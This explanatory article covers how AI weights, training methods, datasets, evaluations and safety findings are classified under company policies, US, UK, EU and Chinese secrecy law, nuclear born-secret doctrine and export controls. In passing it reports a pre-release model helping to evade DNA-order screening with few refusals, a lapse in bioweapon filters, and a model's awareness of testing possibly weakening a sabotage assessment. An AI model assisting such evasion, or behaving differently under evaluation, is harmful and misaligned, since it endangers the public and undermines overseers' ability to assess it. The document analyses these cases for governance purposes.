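# Sensitivity tiers for AI model weights, evaluations, datasets and safety findings

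## Sensitivity tiers and the AI information they cover

A sensitivity tier is a label that indicates how much harm disclosing a piece of information could do, and so determines who may see it and how they must handle it. Governments have long sorted military and diplomatic papers this way. Companies that build advanced AI now hold material that calls for similar sorting: the models themselves, the methods and data that produced them, the tests for dangerous abilities, and the record of how models fail. The public, or officials acting for the public, need some of this material to judge whether a product is safe. Some of it would help a criminal or a hostile state, and a good deal of it falls into both groups.

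A case from late 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties in assigning sensitivity tiers. On October 26 SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of how well an AI agent can evade the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. With every biological safeguard removed, the model scored 69.8%. OpenAI normally guards against such use with separate classifiers that block dangerous traffic and with refusals trained into the model. With the classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request on this test, but an early variant of the new model refused 2.1%.

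SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings to OpenAI on October 30. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. OpenAI released the model on November 17, and the testers published their account on December 2.

At least four kinds of reader could have used that finding at the end of October. OpenAI's safety team needed it immediately and in full, because only they could repair the model. A regulator would have wanted to know that a model was nearing release with one layer of protection nearly absent. Rival developers could have checked their own models for the same lapse. An attacker would have learned that any trick for getting past the classifiers would meet almost no further resistance. By December OpenAI had restored the missing refusals, so it was safe to write about them. The 69.8% score was still accurate, but the score alone would help an attacker far less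 than the logs of the successful attempts. A single test report can therefore contain items of different sensitivity, and some of them can become less sensitive within weeks.

### Label, handling rules and admission list

A tier applies to an artifact, which is any item of AI-related information that somebody can label and protect, from a file of model weights to a two-line incident note. Each tier has three parts. The label indicates how bad disclosure would be. The handling rules specify where holders may store the artifact, whether they may copy or print it, and how they must destroy it. The admission list names the people, or kinds of people, who may see it.

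A company can have one of these parts without the other two. For example, it can correctly stamp a document "restricted" but leave it in a folder that every employee can open. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the US research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), therefore pairs formal sensitivity labels with file-system tags that restrict copying, tracked and watermarked documents, and lists of authorised staff.

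One document can also have different versions for different readers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, the company writes a risk report every three to six months. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal cuts. Outside reviewers, where the policy calls for them, receive a version with only the cuts required by legal prohibitions or the company's own legal rights. The public version may omit more, on grounds that include legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. In an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it cut some passages because they would directly increase the risk of misuse, and others because they would expose commercially sensitive material without enough public benefit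 to justify it. Readers cannot tell from a "confidential" label alone whether the secrecy protects the public or mostly the company.

A person cleared for one sensitivity level can normally also see material at lower levels. A compartment restricts access further, admitting only named people who need an item for their work, however high their general clearance. The US standards agency NIST defines compartmentalization as a "nonhierarchical grouping" that controls access more finely than levels alone can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe for reaching a given capability with much less computing power than competitors use. Dr. Chen, who works on data curation, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat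 channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen saves it on her laptop. With formal compartments, someone on the training team writes a summary of the one relationship she asked about, and a log records the transfer. Chen can do her job either way, but with compartments, a thief who breaks into her account does not get the recipe.

Sensitivity tiers concern confidentiality, which means keeping information from people who should not have it. Security engineers distinguish it from integrity (nobody alters the item without authority) and availability (people entitled to the item can get it when they need it). A dataset that anyone can download needs no confidentiality, but a developer that trains on it has good reason to protect its integrity. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) point out in *Threat Modeling for AI* that an attacker who can change the training data can influence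 the resulting model. They also split confidentiality into four grades of access: reading a whole item, reading part of it, inferring its properties from outside, and observing that someone is using it. A label on a file governs the first two but does little to stop people from inferring properties from a product's public behavior. Protecting confidentiality can also reduce availability. At the strictest of RAND's protection levels, for example, the constraints on staff allow no exceptions even when systems are down.

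### The artifacts

Published inventories of AI assets differ. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues count eight types, including the inputs and outputs of a running model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what developers tend to keep from outsiders: weights, architecture, training details, datasets, exact model versions, sampling procedures and the workings of safeguards. Most of these items fall into five groups for deciding who may see them.

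Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the architecture, which specifies how those numbers fit together, they are enough to run the model. They are stored as large files that anyone with access can copy. A developer can protect the files by keeping them on a few guarded servers and off every laptop, but a thief who obtains them can run and adapt the model without doing any research. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes deliberate public release as having the same effect, since it lets others reuse, modify and adapt the model. Neither theft nor release can be reversed, because copies on other people's machines keep working even if the developer shuts down its own service. Few outsiders have good reason to hold the files, but evaluators do have reason to examine the intermediate values the model computes as it runs, since Bucknall and colleagues find that this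 access permits more powerful tests than reading the model's answers.

Developers also save intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights taken during training. A checkpoint from before safety training can be more useful for misuse than the finished model, because it has no refusals to overcome. Developers therefore restrict access to these versions, but evaluators ask for them because refusals hide the upper limit of what a model can do.

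Algorithmic insights are techniques or know-how that materially improve AI systems. The same training recipe may exist as code, in an internal memo and in researchers' memories, and some of the most valuable insights are short enough to leak in a phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief can't run an insight like a stolen model, but if they have the computing power, data and engineers to use it, the advantage can carry over to every later model. A leak can't be reversed, but the insight loses its value within weeks or years, as others find it independently or something better replaces it. Outside evaluators rarely need the recipe, but they benefit from knowing in outline how the developer trained the model and whether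 it reasons in text that users cannot see.

Training and fine-tuning data consist of text, images, code and human ratings of model answers. Datasets for initial training can be enormous, while a fine-tuning set may fit on a memory stick. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep datasets private, such as the cost of assembling them and the personal or harmful material in them, which can't be recalled once it spreads. Bucknall and colleagues add a less legitimate reason, which is that secrecy can shield a company from copyright liability and from scrutiny of how it handled the data. Auditors looking for illegal content, copyright holders, and evaluators trying to tell reasoning from recall all need access. For example, GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in a typesetting language is less impressive if its training data contained many such drawings.

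An evaluation comprises questions, a method, a pass mark and results, and these parts differ in how much harm their disclosure does. Questions are easy to copy, and if they end up in training data, a good score no longer demonstrates ability. They can be replaced, but writing new ones is slow. In sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, the questions may also be hazardous in themselves. The questions often belong to an outside evaluator, who must keep them from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict in set notation, where P_M is what the model owner wants to keep private and R_E is what the evaluator requires. If P_M ∩ R_E is not empty, there is a privacy problem. If the evaluator's private set P_E and the owner's requirements R_M also overlap, the problem is mutual. Results can be shared more widely than questions. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, the British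 government's testing body, gave the public a first analysis of trends from two years of tests.

Safety findings record how a model fails, how people can misuse it, or how well its safeguards work, and they often fit in a sentence. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues warn that results from validating a model can guide later attacks. That risk is greatest while the fault remains. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026, and roughly 50,000 people had access. During those months, any of them who learned this could have exploited the gap. Afterwards, the finding became evidence of how carefully the company works. A developer cannot make a disclosed finding secret again, but it can often remove most of the danger by fixing the fault.

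Many outsiders have a claim on safety findings, but the answers they seek can also help an attacker. In 2026, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress wrote to Anthropic to ask whether three security incidents, found in a review of 141,006 test runs, were the only ones. The office also complained that the company had not fully answered which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. A legislator needs that answer to judge the company's precautions, but an intruder could use it to decide which systems to target.

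### Sensitivity, model danger and security strength

Arguments about AI security often run together three separate ratings.

| Scale | What it rates | An example | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Harm from disclosing one artifact | Open to all staff, cut from the public version | A repair, an independent discovery, a new use for the item |
| Model danger | What a model could do, or help people do | Able to help novices make known biological weapons | New training, new tools |
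| Security strength | The strongest attacker a system should stop | RAND's SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders | New controls, or lapses in old ones |

The scales are related. Anthropic recommends that, once a model can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, developers across the industry should have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", a level meant to stop most operations by leading state hacking groups. This recommendation ties the strength of security to the danger of the model, but it concerns theft or modification of the weights and does not imply that every document about the model is secret. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) rates organisation charts, board minutes and governance frameworks as relatively low in sensitivity, and developers of very dangerous models have these documents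 too. Conversely, a small and harmless model may use a training method that would be very valuable to a competitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expressly allow a company to protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second, if it judges the weights to be the more likely target.

The names add to the confusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) places Claude Opus 4.6 under "ASL-3" and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under "ASL-2". In that report, these labels denote sets of protections, including filters on use and controls against theft, although they sound like grades of model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds and weight security as separate components of developers' policies, which is the clearer way to think about them.

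### The two errors

Over-classification means giving an artifact a stricter label than the harm from its disclosure warrants. Under-protection means either giving an artifact a label that is too low or giving it the correct label but not applying that label's rules.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other because whoever chooses the label has to guess the harm. If a developer tightens its criteria after a leak, it will catch more dangerous items but also restrict more harmless ones. If it relaxes them after complaints about secrecy, some dangerous items will get through. Access lists involve a similar tradeoff. Each extra person who handles an insight is another route for theft, but may also notice a faulty test or a filter that someone left off.

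This trade-off is sharper because the information that is least risky to share is often the least informative. Board minutes, for example, show what a company intends but reveal little about how its model behaves. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes the same trade-off explicit for outside testers. It grades disclosure as minimal, substantial or comprehensive, and the fuller grades allow more accurate evaluations but expose more information.

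Access to unredacted material can help reviewers judge a developer's claims. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, read the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It also judged several of the supporting claims weak unless backed by further analysis, and thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. A reader of the public version would have had trouble telling whether the missing support had been redacted or did not exist.

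A label that is too strict is easier to undo than one that is too loose, because a developer can lower a label tomorrow but can never retrieve stolen weights. This is a fair argument for erring towards strictness with weights. It is much weaker for safety findings, where delay can also do lasting harm. If a rule had kept SecureBio's October result from the people who train OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra might have gone on sale with its second layer of protection almost missing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns should not impede evaluations critical to safety.

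Finer labelling can reduce both errors at once. Dr. Chen's summary and the different versions of a risk report let readers see the useful parts without the dangerous ones. But someone has to judge every passage, and that person usually works for the developer, which may have commercial reasons to withhold it. For some artifacts, secrecy or export law already determines the tier.

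## When state secrecy law sets the tier

US officials classify information, or formally place it under secrecy law, at three levels set by the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order was still in force in August 2026, when the head of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises federal secrecy, cited it as the source of the current rules in the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). An official may mark information Confidential if a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about which level fits.

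Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials the President designates can classify new information, though they can delegate this power to others in writing. Everyone else copies the labels from existing material. For example, an analyst who summarises a Secret report marks the summary Secret without making a new judgement about harm.

The information must also fall within one of eight subject areas. Several would fit advanced AI, including technological matters related to national security, the vulnerabilities of systems, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. The government must also own or control the information, have produced it, or have had somebody produce it on its behalf. Most AI artifacts fall outside the scheme because they fail this condition, as a company's weights, training recipes and internal test logs normally do. For example, no official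 could have classified SecureBio's logs of the DNA-screening test under the order unless SecureBio was also working for the government.

If a federal agency does the testing, however, the agency has produced the results and can classify them, even though the model belongs to a company. Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified benchmark of this kind for cyber abilities. A developer could therefore learn something about its own product that it is not allowed to publish.

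A further category, controlled unclassified information (CUI), covers material that isn't classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) replaced the various markings that agencies had invented for themselves. They exclude information that a private body holds in its own systems and neither received from an agency nor created for one. Companies come under the rules only through contracts, grants, licences and similar agreements, which can cover new work as well as documents the agency hands over. In September 2026, ISOO (2026) told agencies to give contractors a process for identifying CUI that the contractors develop themselves.

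The 2026 US rules that name AI mostly concern how the government uses it. In March, ISOO (2026) barred agency staff from entering classified information or CUI into AI systems connected to the internet or to other environments that lack the necessary protection. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told defence and intelligence agencies to set up exchanges of AI data and models across their separate secure networks, and announced a classified annex. Also in June, Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

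Officials finalised the framework in August but did not plan to publish it. According to a leak reported in Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. None of the published texts assigns a private company's model to a classification level.

### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain sorts government information into OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. The Cabinet Office introduced these tiers in April 2014, when its Government Security Classifications Policy abolished the PROTECT, RESTRICTED and CONFIDENTIAL markings and moved nearly all routine business into OFFICIAL. The policy defines each tier by the likely attacker as well as the potential harm. At OFFICIAL, departments should expect roughly the same threats as a large private company with valuable information. SECRET is for material that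 needs defending against determined and highly capable attackers. TOP SECRET is for material whose loss could cause widespread loss of life or threaten the security of the country or its allies.

The simplification gave officials fewer labels to confuse, but it also put ordinary emails in the same tier as fairly sensitive files. The Cabinet Office therefore let staff add the marking OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, which tightens the handling rules without creating a fourth tier. The policy covers information that the government generates, so an evaluation that UK AISI writes about a private model has a British tier from the start, while the weights on the developer's own servers have none.

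The Council of the European Union classifies information at four levels under Decision 2013/488/EU. The lowest, EU RESTRICTED, applies where disclosure would be disadvantageous to the interests of the Union or its members. The three higher levels cover harm, serious harm and exceptionally grave prejudice to their essential interests. Companies come under these rules by taking on classified contracts. Since August 2025, Article 78 of the EU's AI Act has separately required officials to keep confidential the trade secrets and source code they obtain in their work, including from developers. This duty binds the officials and does not classify the developer's own copy.

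China's rules reach private companies much more directly. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires data to be graded and protected according to its importance and the harm that tampering, leaks or misuse could do. A national standard in force since October 2024, GB/T 43697, divides data into general, important and core. Important data could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if it leaked. Core data bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy and major public interests, and the state controls it most strictly. A private firm that handles important data must put someone in charge of its security and assess the risks regularly, even if the firm has never worked for the state. Regulations in force since January 2025 also require providers of generative AI services to strengthen the security of their training data and how they process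 it.

The State Secrets Law, which China revised in 2024, is a separate scheme with three levels. Their harm tests are very like the US ones, and state bodies decide what belongs in each level. The revision also requires those bodies to manage data that becomes a state secret when combined with other data, so an assembled dataset could need stricter handling than any of its sources. Neither law lists model weights as a category. A large set of detailed health records may well count as important data, but the two laws leave open whether weights trained on it would too.

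| Scheme | Levels, lowest first | How it reaches a private AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| US classified information | Confidential, Secret, Top Secret | The developer works for the government or holds its information |
| US controlled unclassified information | One category, with some special handling rules | Contracts and other agreements |
| UK | OFFICIAL, SECRET, TOP SECRET | Contracts and information the government shares |
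| EU Council | RESTRICTED, CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET, TOP SECRET | Classified contracts |
| China, state secrets | Secret, highly secret, top secret | The developer holds something a state body has made secret |
| China, data classes | General, important, core | Directly, through the data it handles |

### Contracts and patent secrecy

A US agency that wants to restrict privately made information can use contracts, patent law or nuclear law. Contracts probably matter most in practice, because leading developers want government business. *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (Smith, 2026) reported in March that OpenAI had agreed to deploy models on the Department of War's classified networks. The Decoder described a more ambitious plan to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train models on classified military data. Until then, models could read such data but not learn from it.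 Training would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would need security clearance to see it.

Weights produced this way are the clearest candidates for ordinary classification, because the company would have made them for the government out of classified material. Executive Order 13526 already requires people who restate classified information, or generate it "in new form", to carry the original label forward. The company's original weights outside the facility would be unaffected.

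A company can refuse such terms, but it may lose business. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One policy is that no vendor should be able to disable a model the military depends on, or materially modify it without government approval. The memorandum also offers willing developers help with vetting staff and securing data centres.

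*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 as a precedent for restricting AI research, because the Act lets the government prohibit publication of patent applications with national security implications. A secrecy order can bind inventors who have never agreed to secrecy or taken public money. Each order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. But the process starts with a patent application, which developers don't file for training recipes they keep as trade secrets. The Act is therefore likely to miss the methods that companies guard most closely.

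### Born secret: *United States v. Progressive*

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before governments required it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts how Leo Szilard led colleagues in withholding results that might have helped Nazi Germany build a bomb. One unpublished paper indicated that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists, relying on their own faulty measurements, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it. This kind of secrecy works only if everyone who makes the discovery agrees to stay quiet.

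The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 removes that choice. It creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to generate energy. The category excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from it. Executive Order 13526 leaves Restricted Data entirely to the Act, so the order's ownership condition does not apply.

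Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, while ordinary information is open until an official classifies it. Lawyers call the rule for Restricted Data the "born secret" doctrine. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work.

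Removing information from the Restricted Data category doesn't always make it public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”* describes "Formerly Restricted Data", which is still classified despite its name and mostly concerns how the military uses nuclear weapons. In 2011 the Energy Secretary, Steven Chu, complained to Congress that some sensitive design information had ended up in this second category. The law at the time did not allow his department to move it back to Restricted Data.

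The main test of the doctrine came in 1979. The writer Howard Morland interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and collected public material on the hydrogen bomb. He used this to write an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, explaining how the bomb worked. The Department sued to stop publication. It conceded that the underlying science was public, but argued that the article was dangerous because it set out certain concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

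The Act lets the government seek an injunction against anyone about to violate it, including by communicating Restricted Data with reason to believe that somebody will use it to injure the United States. Judge Robert Warren did not look closely at what the editors believed. As Zhang and Henderson read his ruling, he took the reason to believe as given once the government had shown that the information could cause injury. He also weighed the serious infringement of the magazine's freedom of speech if he wrongly stopped publication against the risk that wrongly allowing it might open the way to thermonuclear war. He granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979.

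The injunction lasted less than six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same material. The government dropped the case, and the appeals court never ruled on whether the injunction was constitutional. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

The case therefore supports the doctrine less than its fame suggests. One trial judge provisionally accepted that a new combination of public facts could be Restricted Data. The injunction then failed in practice because other people could combine the same facts.

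### Could a model contain Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson apply the doctrine to AI in two steps, beginning with model outputs. If a model gives a user instructions for building a nuclear bomb, it may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the answer from public sources as Morland did. They see a "high chance" of liability. Developers would struggle to plead ignorance, since they have warned publicly about such risks. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that it believed models were substantially closer to posing real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

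The argument that an output can be Restricted Data is fairly strong, because the Act's definition does not depend on who or what produced the information. The argument that the developer is liable is weaker. Much of what a model can output about nuclear weapons is already declassified and so is not Restricted Data. Warren's generous reading of "reason to believe" came in a civil case and binds no other court. In a criminal trial, prosecutors would have to prove the developer's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. They could cite a public warning as evidence that the company foresaw misuse, but the company could cite its filters as evidence that it tried to prevent it.

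Prosecutors also have reason to avoid such trials because, as Mark and Scher point out, proving a leak in court can mean revealing more secrets. When the authorities arrested Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 for passing about 150 documents to Israel, including Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, they charged him with espionage rather than under the Atomic Energy Act. An injunction or a subpoena to examine a model's outputs seems a more likely use of the Act against an AI company.

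Zhang and Henderson suggest that open weights might be born secret if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from them. If a developer can stop a closed model from revealing such secrets, perhaps only the outputs would be Restricted Data. They add that the label might apply only to the weights that hold the nuclear information, but developers would find those very hard to identify because a model's knowledge is usually spread across many parameters.

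This distinction is sensible policy but fits awkwardly with the Act. A weapon design in a locked safe is still Restricted Data. Likewise, if weights contain a design in retrievable form, a filter shouldn't change their status. Filters are also too unreliable to determine a legal classification, as the eleven-month lapse in Anthropic's bioweapon filters showed. If a similar lapse in a nuclear filter turned closed weights into Restricted Data, employees without clearance would be handling nuclear secrets until someone restored the filter.

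The difference between open and closed models makes more sense as a difference in when communication happens. A developer that publishes weights communicates everything in them at once and can't take it back, so the government would have to seek an injunction before release. Each answer from a closed model is a separate communication, and the developer can block the next one. On this reading, both sets of weights might contain Restricted Data, but the government would have a much more urgent reason to act against the open release.

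Developers also have trouble finding out whether their model's answers fall under secrecy law, because the information they would need to compare them with is itself secret. Zhang and Henderson note that private conversations with officials might work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones. They ask the government for clear thresholds and guidance on testing. They also question whether restricting information is the right approach if an ordinary person with a capable model can reconstruct the secrets. Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium would still work in that case.

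### Weights and research as speech

Any wider scheme for making AI information secret would be subject to the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from publishing rather than punishing them afterwards. Mark and Scher argue that classifying privately produced AI research would be a classic prior restraint. To defend it, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Academic research would have the strongest protection, and commercial research perhaps somewhat less.

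The government would find it hard to justify blocking publication of most training methods. A more efficient method does no immediate damage, because a reader must still train a model with it. The government could make a better case against publishing a specific, working method for removing a dangerous model's safeguards, because an attacker could use it the same day.

Whether weights are speech at all is a separate question. The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, a researcher challenged the licence he needed to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal appeals court treated his source code as protected expression because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It did not extend that protection to object code, which instructs a machine. The decision does not bind later courts. The courts in *Junger v. Daley* and *Universal City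 Studios v. Corley* also recognised that code can be expressive, but took into account that it also performs functions.

Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which people don't read. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, likewise argues that weights work mainly as machine-readable instructions. If courts agree, the government will be able to restrict disclosure of weights more easily than disclosure of training methods. Training methods would get more protection because people can read them, which has little to do with which of the two is more harmful to disclose.

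An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view. It argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to count as "pure speech". Restrictions on them would then face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, replies that a law can restrict weights because of the dangerous things they enable, regardless of what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code.

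The reply seems much stronger when a rule targets a demonstrated capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, than when officials restrict a model because they dislike its political answers. Even a rule aimed at capabilities can burden speech, because people use models to write and to learn. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, but that the First Amendment gives some weaker protection to tools that help people speak and listen.

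Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights under the First Amendment unclear but recommends building its protections into any licensing system. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship, requiring the censor to decide quickly, go promptly to court and bear the burden of proof. These protections would slow a regulator somewhat but make its decisions more likely to survive a challenge.

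Mark and Scher find no standing authority for the government to classify AI research and conclude that Congress would have to grant it explicitly. They doubt that the Defense Production Act, which presidents use to secure supplies for national defence, could provide that authority. Even with a new law, they expect AI secrecy to be harder to enforce than nuclear secrecy, because building a bomb requires materials that the public can't easily get as well as knowledge, while AI hardware is much more widely available.

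## When export control law sets the tier

Most AI artifacts fall outside US classification because the government neither owns nor produced them, but export control law has no such condition. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, cover all items in the United States and all items of US origin anywhere, with listed exceptions. A company's weights, training recipes and test logs can therefore fall under the EAR even if no official has seen them.

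An item can fall under the EAR without needing a licence. An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips, for example, come under 3A090. *Part 734*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives the designation EAR99 to items that are covered but not listed. These usually need a licence only for embargoed countries or particular users and uses. *Part 734* also provides a temporary category, 0Y521, for items that BIS wants to control while it decides where they belong.

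The licence requirement then depends on who will receive the item, where, and for what purpose. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives an example in which the same technical information may need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, may need one for a South African living in the United States, and may be impossible to send lawfully to a Russian in Russia.

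The ECCN works as a label, and the licence rules determine who may receive the technology, by country. This is a crude way to control access. Passing controlled technology to another American inside the United States is not an export, so the EAR do little to keep it from an American who has no need to see it. They can still restrict sharing it with a foreign colleague in the same office, because releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation can be a release, and so can a look at a screen that reveals the technology. A company can, however, store unclassified technology on servers abroad without exporting it if the company encrypts it end to end to a specified standard and does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as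 China.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing privately to a company. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about specific customers in China. The letters often precede a broader public rule.

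### Published weights

Unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the EAR once its owner publishes it. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines this as making it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough. The exclusion also covers some steps before publication, such as sending a dataset or an algorithm to a journal's reviewers with the intention of making it public.

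Suppose a developer needs a licence to export its model weights to a certain country. It must get the government's permission to send them to one carefully vetted researcher there, but it can post them for anyone to download, including that researcher, without a licence. A tier based on harm would restrict the public release more tightly than the private one.

The exclusion makes sense for information that is already widely available, since controlling it would be futile and would hinder research. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the exclusion reflects the First Amendment's protection of access to information. The exclusion makes less sense for a first release, because that is when the information spreads. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication,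 but only at the right chokepoints.

BIS has made exceptions to the rule that published material normally falls outside the EAR. Files that a computer-controlled machine can use to make a gun remain under the EAR even after someone posts them online, and so does some published encryption software. BIS could try to write a similar exception for dangerous weights, although a rule against publishing them would face constitutional objections as a prior restraint. Without such an exception, BIS can't use an "is informed" letter on weights that are already public, because these letters apply only to items subject to the EAR.

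The exclusion means the burden of export law falls on developers who keep their weights secret. Probably few companies would publish a model just to avoid the paperwork, because a company that sells access to a closed model would be giving its product away.

### Category 4E091

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS created a control list entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. It was part of the "AI Diffusion Rule", which also set worldwide licensing rules for advanced chips. The entry covered the parameters of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, counting later training such as fine-tuning (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Models with publicly released weights were exempt. *The Open-Weight Paradox* observes that this left only a narrow class of closed models under control.

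The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) came close to a full sensitivity tier for those models. Exporters could send the weights without a licence to companies headquartered in certain allied countries, provided the recipients were outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries and stored the weights in a facility that met specified security guidelines. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers produced abroad with controlled US chips. Cloud companies had to treat some training jobs for foreign customers as a warning sign and ask whether the customer planned to export the finished model. The label was less well designed, because it depended on how much computation went into a model and ignored what the model could do.

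Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The wording of that announcement led to a long disagreement about whether the rule still existed. In the web version, Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while in the PDF it had "initiated" one. Harvard Law Review, for example, wrote in June 2026 that BIS had rescinded the rule in May 2025.

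That was wrong at the time. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, answered a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren about the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect, and Commerce accepted that it remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury then advised exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against the 2025 rule, because the government has five years to bring a case.

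The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and confirmed that the government had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions that BIS removed. The category was therefore law for about 22 months. Closed weights now have no entry of their own on the control list. They can still be subject to the EAR, so the government can restrict them through rules on particular users and uses, or by letter.

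### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government used a letter in June 2026, while 4E091 was still technically in force. On June 12, Anthropic received a directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had just released. The company needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

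Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for the controls. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

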